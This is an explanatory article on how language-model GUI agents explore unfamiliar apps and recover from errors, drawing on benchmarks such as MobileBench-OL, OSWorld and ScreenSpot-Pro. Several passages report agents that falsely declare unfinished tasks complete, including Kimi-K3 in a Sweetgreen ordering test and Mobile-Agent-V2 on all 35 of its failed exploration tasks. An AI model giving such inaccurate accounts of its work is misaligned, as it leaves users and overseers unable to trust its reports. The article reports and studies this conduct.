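# How language-model agents explore unfamiliar software and recover from errors

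## How an agent operates software it has not seen

A GUI agent is a language-model system that operates software by clicking, typing and scrolling in its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus, icons and buttons that people use. Because it works from the screen, it needs no special connection to each program and can in principle use apps its developers did not anticipate. Commercial agents already browse the web, manage files and run desktop applications. Users often state only the result they want and leave the agent to work out the steps. In an unfamiliar app, the agent then has to explore, and it will sometimes make mistakes and have to recover from them.

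### The loop of looking and acting

Most GUI agents run the same short loop. The system takes a screenshot. A model reads it alongside the user's goal, reasons about what to do, and issues an action, say a tap at a given point. The software responds, and the next screenshot shows the result. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the loop as

aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

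Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, mₜ is what it has kept from earlier steps, and aₜ is the action it then takes. The policy π is in practice the language model with its prompt and surrounding software. The sign ~ means that the model samples its action from the possible actions, so two attempts from the same screen can lead to different actions.

In each turn of the loop, the model has to choose an intention, such as "open Settings", and then translate it into the right place on the screen, which is called grounding. It can identify the right button and still miss it by a small distance, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) illustrates with the smartphone agent AppAgent. After the action, the agent should check whether it had the intended effect. Some systems give these jobs to separate modules, while others use one model for all of them.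 The loop runs until the agent declares the task complete or reaches its step limit. The full sequence of screens and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

Systems differ in what they give the model at each step. A screenshot shows the interface as a person would see it, including icons, but the model must work out which areas are buttons. An accessibility tree, the list of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser keeps for screen readers, describes the controls in text. On the web, an agent may also read the page's code. This text is precise when correct, but Bai and colleagues describe it as often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what the screen displays. The raw code of a web page can also reach 800,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Developers therefore prune it, which risks removing a control the agent needs.

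The remaining input is recent history. Without it, an agent would have no record of having already tried a menu. Screenshots take a lot of memory, so developers cap the history or replace it with summaries. In one set-up that the survey covers, five screenshots could take more than 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

### A worked example: customer service in Bilibili

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks in Chinese phone apps, includes searching for Pokémon and contacting customer service in the video app Bilibili. Each task has four "golden steps", the steps needed by a person who knows the app. Wu and colleagues rate the search easy and the customer-service task hard, because customer service lies deep in the interface and a newcomer cannot be sure which heading leads there.

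An agent has to start from areas that sound related, such as Personal Space or Customization, scroll to find entries beyond the edge of the screen, and go back when an area turns out to be wrong. The benchmark limits each attempt to three times the number of golden steps. Here the limit is twelve steps, eight more than the golden four. A wrong turn one screen deep takes two steps, one to enter and one to leave, so four of them use up the eight extra steps even without any scrolling.

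Software can be more or less unfamiliar to an agent. Bilibili is in the benchmark because it is the most popular app in its category, and a model may well have been trained on screenshots or help pages for it. But the agent lacks reliable information about how the current version is laid out with this user's account and settings.

### What the screen leaves out

An agent sees only one of an app's many screens at a time, so it has to act on incomplete information. The standard model for this in decision theory is the partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of error recovery on desktop computers, defines a computer-use task as a process of this kind, and the definition also applies to phones.

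| Symbol | Meaning | In the Bilibili task |
|---|---|---|
| sᵢ | The full state of the device after step i; S is the set of all possible states | The open screen, plus the account, the settings and everything else stored in the app |
| aᵢ | The action at step i; A is the set of all possible actions | A tap, a scroll, a press of "back" |
| oᵢ | The observation before that action; O is the set of all possible observations | The current screenshot |
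| Ω | The rule that turns a state into an observation: oᵢ = Ω(sᵢ₋₁) | The display, which draws one screen and omits the rest |
| T | The rule that gives the next state: sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) | What the app does when the agent taps an icon |
| l and s₀ | The instruction and the starting state | The request for customer service, and the phone as the agent finds it |
| Hᵢ₋₁ | The history of earlier observations and actions | The screens visited so far and the taps made on them |

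The agent then samples its action, aᵢ ~ π(· | l, oᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁), where the bar means "given" and the dot stands for any possible action. This is the survey's formula in different notation, with the instruction l as the goal and the history Hᵢ₋₁ as the memory.

Ω hides most of the state from the agent: files, database entries, settings, and every screen except the open one. In software the agent has not seen, it does not know T either, so it can predict what an icon will do only by analogy with other apps. Opening a menu is often the only way for it to learn what the menu contains, though this may look wasteful compared with the four golden steps.

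Hidden state also lets a mistake go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues describe a test in which the model Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual order with the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but continued anyway, and the mistake became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. Most agent software shows the model only the latest screenshots, 20 in these tests, so by then the model could no longer see the screen that could have revealed the mistake.

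### The parts of the process

An imagined attempt at the Bilibili task shows that it requires several separate abilities. The agent first reads the visible controls, some of which may be icons without text. If none of them mentions customer service, it has to reveal more controls by scrolling or opening a submenu. It then has to choose among several branches that look possible. If it picks Customization, the screen that opens works properly but has nothing to do with customer service, and the agent has to notice this, an ability called error awareness. It then has to return to a point where other branches are still open, which is called backtracking, and choose an untried one.

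An agent can be weak in one of these abilities and strong in the others. An agent that can name every icon will still fail if it keeps scrolling through the wrong menu. One that usually guesses the right branch rarely has to backtrack, so a weakness in backtracking appears only when a guess is wrong. A single success rate for the whole task combines these abilities and doesn't show which one is weak.

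### Own errors and disturbances

An own error is a mistake that the agent makes itself, like the choice of Customization above. Papers also call this a "policy-induced error", after the policy π. A disturbance is a problem that comes from outside the agent. Wu and colleagues simulate four kinds: an action that runs more than once, an action that the system never carries out, a page that stays stuck loading, and a pop-up such as an advertisement or a permission request. In the part of the benchmark that tests for this, each step has a 20% chance of one of these disturbances. At that rate, even a four-step attempt in which the agent makes no mistakes would avoid disturbances only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

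Recovering from a pop-up is different from recovering from the agent's own mistake, such as opening the wrong menu. A pop-up is visible in the next screenshot, and the agent only has to find the close button. A wrong menu looks like any other menu, so to leave it the agent has to reconsider an earlier decision, perhaps one it made several screens ago. The two kinds of problem can overlap. If the agent taps when it should have waited for a slow page, the benchmark applies the tap to whatever page appears next, so the delay leads to an error by the agent.

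The few earlier benchmarks of recovery relied largely on errors that researchers had inserted by hand, which seem to be a poor substitute for the errors agents actually make. Hu and colleagues annotated 619 failed attempts by six agents, identifying the root cause of each, defined as the action that first put the attempt off course. Bad decisions (planning) and misread screens (perception) accounted for 57.3% of root causes. In GUI-Reflection, a training set with inserted errors, 71.2% were execution errors, the category that includes invalid clicks. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, since GUI-Reflection's phone trajectories average fewer than four steps, while Hu and colleagues used long desktop workflows. Still, an agent that can handle pop-ups and missed clicks may be unable to recognise that it is in the wrong menu.

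### Where computer use stands in late 2026

The usual measure of general ability has been OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop systems. Each task takes a person about two minutes and an agent some 30 steps, and agents now complete most of them. In August 2026, the top system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, scored 90.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. Scores are somewhat lower when graders assess the steps an agent takes as well as the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used language models to judge more than 2,800 subgoals across some 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

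*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) is a much harder successor to OSWorld. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. In one workflow, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement portal, find the correct amount in messy receipts, and trace the order through email and bank records. Partway through, it receives a new email that changes the task.

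OSWorld 2.0 results are reported as two scores. Full completion, or "binary" accuracy, is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Partial credit is the average share of checkpoints passed, out of about 27 per task. When the benchmark was released in June 2026, the best agent scored 20.6% on full completion. In early December, the top score on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard was 44.33%. Developers also publish their own results, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the tracking site Steel collects them with notes on how the runs differed.

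| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues, best at release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI, current leader |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI, second place |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run with modified tasks and grading, listed by Steel |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, only tasks that work offline |
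| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google's own run, only tasks that work offline, listed by Steel |

The scores in these rows are not strictly comparable. Steel warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading. Snorkel AI also lists another run of Claude Opus 5, with the same effort setting and tool-call method, at 31.43% full completion, 13 points below the leading entry. The improvement since June is probably real, but its size is uncertain because some of the rise in scores may come from changes in the benchmark or the test set-up.

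That leaderboard does not include the newest models, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented in November. These models lead the leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, in which agents carry out professional tasks through both graphical interfaces and a text terminal. Snorkel AI reports pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2.

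None of these scores measures exploration alone. Yuan and colleagues attributed the failures they saw mostly to dropped constraints, missed messages and skipped checks, and much less to basic control of the interface. They also found that agents spent under 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors. A capable desktop agent may also hardly look at the menus. Hu and colleagues observed that frontier agents tend to use the command line when they have one, and then take few or no screenshots. Phone apps such as Bilibili seldom offer a command-line alternative.

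## Being given a goal instead of steps

How much an agent has to explore depends partly on whether the user lists the steps or states only the goal. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes some desktop tasks written both ways. In one, the agent has to create three empty tracks in the audio editor Audacity, name them Drums, Bass and Synth, and save the project. The goal-only version states only that result. The step-by-step version adds that new tracks come from Tracks > Add New > Mono Track, that an arrow next to a track's name opens the renaming option, and that Ctrl+S saves the project.

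When an agent is given named steps, most of its work is matching words in the instructions to labels on the screen. It reads "Tracks" in the instruction, finds "Tracks" on the screen and clicks it. It can still click in the wrong place, skip a line or mistype a name, but each instruction also helps it check the previous step. If the next instruction mentions "Add New" and that label is not on the screen, the last click probably went wrong.

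With only a goal, the agent has to choose its own route and has no listed steps to check it against, so a wrong choice can look like progress. The agent also cannot easily tell a hidden function from a missing one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark OSWorld-Pro, point out that when a menu has unopened submenus, a feasible subgoal can look impossible until someone finds the option. This may be why the best language-model judge they tested scored only 61.9 out of 100 at labelling subgoals as feasible or not, while people scored 91.6. An agent halfway through a task has less information than the judge, which could see the whole recorded attempt.

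*COGENT* (2026), a paper on simulating software users, includes a small demonstration of how prior knowledge affects an agent that has to open File Manager from a row of unfamiliar icons. An agent with an empty memory picked Document three times, then Browser, then Document again, and then File Manager. An agent with notes in memory on what the icons mean and how to open them was right on its first action. Both agents had noticed the correct icon, a blue face, at the start. A single demonstration gives no error rate, but the first agent kept returning to an entry it had already tried, a mistake that named steps would have ruled out.

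### A calculation with three menu levels

Suppose a function lies three menu levels deep, and at each level the right entry is the agent's first choice 70% of the time and its second choice 20% of the time. An agent that never backs out has to guess right three times in a row, so it succeeds 34% of the time (0.7³). An agent that always notices a wrong entry and tries its second choice gets through each level 90% of the time, so it succeeds 73% of the time (0.9³).

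Most agents would fall in between. If r is the share of wrong entries that the agent notices, its chance of success is (0.7 + 0.2r)³.

| Share of wrong entries noticed | Success at each level | Success over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 34% |
| 35% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 84% | 59% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% |

The agent's success rate more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, even though it knows the same amount about menus in every row. Naming the steps would remove the guessing. If the agent carried out each of the three named clicks correctly 97% of the time, it would succeed in 0.97³, or 91%, of attempts.

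The calculation is too favourable to the agent in two ways. It assumes that the agent never leaves a correct menu by mistake, which an agent quick to doubt its choices would sometimes do. It also ignores the extra taps needed when the agent is slow to notice a wrong turn. Under a limit of three times the golden steps, a three-tap task allows nine taps. If the agent recognises each wrong entry as soon as it opens, a detour takes two taps and the limit leaves room for three detours. If it goes one screen deeper before noticing, a detour takes four taps and only one fits.

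### The exploration tasks in MobileBench-OL

MobileBench-OL, the source of the Bilibili example, is one of the few benchmarks with a separate set of tasks in which the route is not obvious. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,080 tasks for 80 Chinese apps, divided them into five subsets, and ran them on real phones with logged-in accounts. Every task starts on the app's home page because most of the agents could not reliably open the right app.

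| Subset | Tasks | Apps | Average golden steps | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 310 | 12 | 5.61 | The main functions of popular apps |
| Long-Tail | 340 | 68 | 5.38 | Basic tasks in less common apps |
| Long-Horizon | 60 | 12 | 22.73 | Tasks of at least 20 steps |
| GUI-Reasoning | 60 | 12 | 6.22 | Functions that the agent has to look for |
| Noise-Robust | 310 | 12 | 5.61 | The Base tasks with simulated disturbances |

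For the GUI-Reasoning tasks, Wu and colleagues rate difficulty by the kind of exploration a task requires. Reading an icon that has no text adds 0.5 to a task's weight. Finding a function not visible on the current page, such as one behind a "More" button or below the edge of the screen, adds 1. Working through nested menus adds 2. Tasks with a total weight of up to 1 are easy (13 tasks), those above 1 and up to 2 are medium (24), and those above 2 are hard (23).

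Opening the scan function in the news app Toutiao requires recognising one icon, so its difficulty weight is 0.5. Contacting Bilibili's customer service has a weight of 3 because it involves nested menus and one hidden function. Setting a timer that turns Bilibili off after 15 minutes has a weight of 4 because both Settings and the timer are hidden. The designers set the weights by judging which abilities are harder, but the weights do separate difficulty from length. Changing a Bilibili avatar takes six golden steps and has a weight of 1.5, while the customer-service task takes four and has a weight of 3.

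An automatic checker looks for screen elements and taps that occur only in successful attempts. In the customer-service task, a tap on either "Customer Service" or "Help Center" counts, however the agent got there. The agent also has to declare the task complete.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 agents, and the table gives success rates for the seven that solved more than 20% of the Base tasks. UI-TARS-1.5 is an open 7-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, trained to operate interfaces. Mobile-Agent-V2 prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o separately to plan, decide and reflect on the result, and uses another model to describe icons. M3A and T3A also use GPT-4o, but T3A does not use screenshots.

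| Agent | Base | Long-Tail | Long-Horizon | GUI-Reasoning | Noise-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 61.0% | 41.8% | 15.0% | 38.3% | 56.8% |
| UI-TARS | 46.8% | 32.9% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 41.0% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 33.5% | 3.3% | 41.7% | 37.4% |
| M3A | 40.6% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 25.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.3% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 21.7% | 27.1% |
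| T3A | 21.6% | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 5.8% |

Base and GUI-Reasoning tasks are similar in length, so length alone is unlikely to explain why agents score lower on GUI-Reasoning. UI-TARS-1.5 drops by almost 23 percentage points, while Mobile-Agent-V2 drops by only 5. The agents had the most trouble with hard tasks. UI-TARS-1.5 solved 8 of the 13 easy tasks, 10 of the 24 medium ones and 5 of the 23 hard ones, while Mobile-Agent-V2 solved 7, 12 and 6. M3A solved only one hard task.

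The two leading agents failed in different ways. Mobile-Agent-V2 declared all 35 of its failed GUI-Reasoning tasks complete, so 58.3% of its attempts ended in early termination. UI-TARS-1.5 terminated early in 21.7% of attempts and ran out of steps with the task unfinished in another 40.0%. On the Base tasks, it ran out of steps this way in only 19.4% of attempts, and the increase accounts for nearly all of its drop in performance. A higher step limit might therefore have helped UI-TARS-1.5, but it would not have helped Mobile-Agent-V2, which always stopped on its own.

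### How far to trust the comparison

The two subsets contain different tasks, so the drop may partly reflect something other than exploration. With only 60 GUI-Reasoning tasks, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop for UI-TARS-1.5, but Mobile-Agent-V2's 5-point drop could easily be noise.

Wu and colleagues write that UI-TARS-1.5 has the highest success rate in all five subsets, but in their table Mobile-Agent-V2 leads on GUI-Reasoning, by 25 tasks to 23. A lead of two tasks is too small to rank the agents. Still, it is odd that Mobile-Agent-V2 catches up on tasks that require exploration when it is so far behind on Base tasks. GPT-4o's general knowledge of apps can't fully explain this, because M3A uses the same model and also reflects on its actions, yet it fell by 16 points. The model that describes icons for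 Mobile-Agent-V2 may have helped, but Wu and colleagues did not test the agent without it.

The checker seems sound. Human reviewers of UI-TARS-1.5's attempts put its success rate at 63.5% on Base and 40.0% on GUI-Reasoning, a gap about as large as before.

The twelve-step limit leaves less room for exploration than it first appears to. The four golden steps to Bilibili's customer service go through the Help Center, but Wu and colleagues remark that people usually don't realise this and may take seven steps through Settings. An agent that takes this more natural route has five steps to spare, enough for two one-screen detours instead of four.

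Successful attempts were also fairly direct. On the GUI-Reasoning tasks it solved, UI-TARS-1.5 averaged 1.43 times the golden steps, or two or three extra steps on a six-step task. Its average on Base tasks was almost the same, at 1.41. M3A's successes took 1.05 times the golden steps. These agents seem to have succeeded mostly when their early guesses were good, and seldom by recovering from several bad ones.

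A more basic problem is that the Base tasks are also goals. "Search for Pokémon on Bilibili" doesn't specify which controls to use. It is easier than the customer-service task because the search box is already visible. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a less obvious route, and provides little evidence about what would happen if the user listed the steps.

The benchmark does contain some step-by-step tasks, which Wu and colleagues wrote so that UI-TARS-1.5 could undo the changes on the phones after each round of tests. The instructions describe every tap. To switch off a message filter in Bilibili, for example, the agent has to open the "My" page, scroll down to Settings, open Message Settings and tap the switch. The exploration tasks involve the same kind of hidden control and nested menu. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 21 of the 23 reset tasks that belong to GUI-Reasoning, or 91.3%,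 compared with 38.3% of the goals.

That gap probably overstates the benefit of steps. Only some of the goals have a reset task, because many change nothing on the phone. And if the agent failed to switch a setting on in the original task, it has nothing to undo, and its instructions are to stop.

### The same task with and without steps

A fairer test gives one agent the same tasks both as goals and as step-by-step instructions. AndroidControl, a phone dataset from 2024, includes an overall goal for each of its 15,283 demonstrations and a separate instruction for each step. But in offline tests on such data, researchers show the agent a stored screenshot and compare its action with a recorded answer. As Wu and colleagues note, these tests cannot handle tasks with several valid routes. The agent also never sees the consequences of a wrong choice, so the tests cannot measure how it recovers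 from errors.

Zhou and colleagues compared giving goals with giving steps on working desktop software. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 176 tasks that depend mainly on following an application's workflow. The model attempted each task once with only the goal and once with steps that specified the menu paths, dialog buttons and order of actions. The starting state, checker and permitted actions were the same both times. GPT-5.4 passed 59.7% of the tasks with goals alone and 60.2% with steps, a difference of one task. With steps, the average time per task fell 21%, from 397 to 315 seconds.

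GPT-5.4 could evidently find most of the routes itself, though this took extra time, and the remaining failures mostly had other causes. This is surprising given the same paper's error analysis. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 from the full set of 440 tasks and attributed 38.7% to trouble finding controls and 61.3% to trouble carrying out the workflow, such as doing things in the wrong order or missing a confirmation. Naming the steps should have prevented some failures of both kinds. They warn that the categories overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it does not know the workflow. Some tasks were also long. Agents ran out of steps while building a four-page diagram, and telling them where the buttons are would shorten that job only a little.

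The result may not carry over to vaguer requests, because the goals in this benchmark are exact. The Audacity task, for example, specifies the track names, their order and the file. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) reports a similar result for demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Agents passed between 85.7% and 88.1% of the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, whether or not they had a demonstration. Demonstrations helped on tasks whose descriptions left the procedure ambiguous.

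Familiarity with the software seems to matter even more. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen models the same tasks with and without a tutorial for each task. The tasks were 360 from OSWorld, which covers everyday desktop programs, and 169 from ScienceBoard, which covers specialised scientific software. For 110 of the OSWorld tasks, people found a tutorial online and checked it by following it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other tutorials after searching the web and looking at each task's opening screenshot. The table gives the results for agents with no other aids. The OSWorld runs had a limit of 50 steps.

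| Model | OSWorld, goal only | OSWorld, with tutorial | ScienceBoard, goal only | ScienceBoard, with tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 45.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 51.7% | 14.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 68.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

On everyday software, the benefit of steps shrinks from 11 points for the weakest model to under 3 for the strongest. On scientific software, even the strongest gains 15 points. This fits the result for GPT-5.4. A capable model already knows how to use common programs, so steps add little, but it lacks that knowledge for niche ones.

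When runs were limited to 15 steps, a tutorial raised the scores of the two Qwen3-VL models more than 35 additional steps did. Qwen3.8-27B gained more from the additional steps, which raised its score from 57.4% to 65.7% without a tutorial, while the tutorial alone raised it to 60.7%. Apparently, the strongest model was better than the weaker ones at using extra steps to work things out for itself.

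Part of the gain on ScienceBoard may come from learning which operations a task requires, rather than from finding controls. Tutorials for scientific software explain both, and a newcomer might not know the required operations even with every menu visible. In a sample of tasks where the agents failed despite the help, Nguyen and colleagues found tutorials that were partly right but left out steps.

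Agents also struggle with specialised software when the steps are explicit. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026), researchers gave screen-operating agents their tasks one step at a time, and the agents passed about 60% to 65% of the steps. The paper attributes the agents' overall weakness to planning over long tasks, and getting separate steps did make them faster, but an agent that fails more than a third of single steps has other problems too. If the failures were independent, an agent with a 65% pass rate would complete four steps in a row only 18% of the time.

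When the user gives only a goal, the steps can come from a manual or from the agent's earlier practice with the software. The system in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) looks up the relevant parts of a manual and turns the goal into a plan that names buttons and keyboard shortcuts. In *OSExpert* (2026), agents try out the software in advance and store the procedures that work. This raised success on the paper's own tests from near zero to roughly 20–30%, mostly because of the stored procedures, according to the paper.

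### Learning the steps from one recording

Steps can also come from a person who does the task once. In *Instruction Agent*, Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025) recorded the mouse clicks, keystrokes and screenshots of people performing OSWorld tasks. GPT-4o turned each recording into written steps, which the agent then followed on the same task. After each step, a verifier compared the screenshots from before and after to decide whether the step had worked. If it had not, a "backtracker" tried to restore the earlier screen so the agent could repeat the step.

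The agent solved 12 of 20 tasks, or 60%, while three leading agents of the time that worked from goals alone solved none. The 0% results from how the tasks were chosen, because Li and colleagues drew the 20 at random from the 130 OSWorld tasks that all three of those agents had already failed. Agents vary from run to run, so the same three would probably have solved a few on another try, and the gap probably overstates the effect of the steps. Li and colleagues also did not run their own agent without the steps, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the recording and how much from the rest of the system.

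It does give some idea of what remains difficult once the agent knows the steps. Without the verifier and the backtracker, the agent solved 8 tasks, so following the list was enough for those. With the verifier alone it solved 9, and with both it solved 12. The backtracker's contribution is uncertain, because removing it lowered the total by three tasks, but Li and colleagues report only two tasks in which a wrong action made it necessary. In many of the eight tasks that the full agent failed, it clicked in the wrong place despite detailed instructions.

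Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, when the best OSWorld score they could cite was 42.9%, and the MobileBench-OL agents come from the same period. Agents now complete most OSWorld tasks from goals alone, so the absolute numbers in both studies are out of date. It is less clear whether the drop on exploration tasks has also shrunk, because those results cover only older agents.

### What a failure score leaves out

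Most of the scores above are all-or-nothing, so an agent that opens the right submenu but misses the last switch gets the same zero as one that never leaves the home page. OSWorld-Pro also measures partial progress, with an average of 9.2 subgoals per task. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed every feasible subgoal in almost the same share of tasks, 75.7% and 74.8%. But Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6% of subgoals, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If tasks have roughly equal numbers of subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly three quarters of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Claude Opus 5 about 40%.

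Agents also vary widely in how many steps they spend on a subgoal they never complete. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 8 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 29. When the subgoal was impossible, for example because the menu option did not exist, Claude Opus 5 gave up after about 10 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 after 40. Giving up early saves time on impossible subgoals, but it could also make an agent stop looking for a function that exists but is hidden.

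An agent that succeeds may also have wandered along the way. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several Windows applications, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.3% on intermediate goals and 20.4% on the final result. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that agents often wander through workflows. But some gap would appear anyway, because the final result usually depends on getting all the intermediate goals right. An agent that took a direct route but made one mistake per task would show the same pattern.

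Benchmarks sometimes wrongly score an agent's attempt as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes an audit of 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failed. Two language models reviewed every attempt, and people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its solution. In the other 7 the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery.

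Goal-only tasks carry a particular risk that a checker will reject a valid solution, because the user has left the route open and the checker's designers may not foresee every valid one. In the audit, this kind of rejection happened in 8 of the 57 OSWorld attempts. To avoid it, *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state of the computer and accepts the checkpoints in any order.

Such errors distort low scores most. If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, as in the audit, a score of 60% should be about 64%, and a score of 20% about 29%. The 10.7% figure is uncertain, since individual reviewers' rates for the 104 attempts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The auditors also looked only at recorded failures, so they could not estimate how often a checker accepts an attempt that should have failed, which would make scores too high.

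The reviewers also diagnosed the 122 genuine failures. Clicking the wrong place or control caused only 7.4% of them. Another 16.4% were planning loops, in which the agent could not come up with a different approach. In the largest group, 29.5%, the agent had a workable plan but kept repeating an action that changed nothing. The language models' diagnoses agreed only moderately, and the two kinds of repetition are hard to tell apart. In the clearest case, an agent working in business software clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

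## Unlabelled icons and controls hidden from view

An agent that has only a goal must first find a control that could achieve it. That control may be an icon without text, or it may be off-screen until the agent scrolls. The function may also respond to a gesture, such as a long press, that nothing on the screen suggests. MobileBench-OL gives a hidden function twice the difficulty weight of an unlabelled icon, and results from newer tests are broadly consistent with that ranking. The best models now find most icons, but many agents click something visible when they should scroll.

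### Recognising an icon and clicking on it

To use an icon, an agent has to interpret the symbol and click in the right place. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, tested only the interpretation. They drew a box around a control in a screenshot and asked a multiple-choice question about its function, so the model did not have to locate anything. The models generally identified the functions of individual controls correctly. They were weaker at recognizing the state of the software, such as whether a button is enabled, and they often confused clicks with other actions. On all 3,483 questions, *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports 73.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 75.5% for the paper's own GUI-Owl-1.5, which did particularly well on the functions of controls.

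*GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a model recognised 100 targets with how well it clicked on them. The targets came from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software in which each instruction describes one control. In the recognition test, the model saw an enlarged quarter of the screen and up to eight numbered close-ups, and had to give the number of the correct close-up. In the clicking test, it saw the whole screenshot and had to give a point to click.

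| Model | Recognised the target | Clicked on the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 99% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 94% | 46% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 90% | 39% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 88% | 82% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 78% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% | 1% |

Gemma's score of 16% is barely better than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight close-ups. Most of the other models recognised far more targets than they hit. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between recognising and hitting targets, because choosing among eight close-ups is easier than searching a full screen. The 100 targets include text as well as icons.

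Much of the loss comes from the size of the image. Many services shrink a large screenshot before the model reads it, and the model divides it into small square patches. A toolbar icon can end up smaller than one patch and blend into its surroundings. Across the eight models, direct clicks hit only 7% of targets smaller than half a patch, compared with about 60% of those that filled a patch or more. Even GPT-6.1-Sol, which received every screenshot at full size, missed a 23-by-23-pixel "Chip planner" icon in all three attempts on the original screenshot. It hit the icon in all three attempts when Fu and colleagues enlarged the image by half, so it evidently could recognise the symbol but needed a larger image to place the click.

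### How far icons lag behind text

ScreenSpot-Pro labels each of its 1,581 targets as text or icon, so results for the two can be compared. The table combines results from Fu and colleagues with a score for GPT-6 Astra from *GroundAnything* (2026). That paper gives separate scores for each type of software, and combining these gives about 96% for text and 88% for icons. The last two columns show results with GUI-Lens, a procedure that lets the model choose part of the screen to enlarge, check that the target is inside, and repeat until it can place the click.

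| Model | Text | Icons | Text, with zooming | Icons, with zooming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 63.4% | 94.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8% | 38.9% | 90.6% | 68.9% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 57.8% | 26.7% | 88.1% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.3% | 9.3% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24.1% | 8.9% | 89.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.6% | 2.3% | 85.5% | 43.7% |

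With zooming, all six models score between 85% and 94% on text, however low their scores were without it. Their icon scores still range from 44% to 78%. Part of the reason is that GUI-Lens also gives the model a list of the words on the screen and their positions, which helps little when the target has no words. But if locating the target were the only difficulty, enlarging it should have brought the icon scores closer together, so the remaining spread probably reflects differences in how well the models know the symbols.

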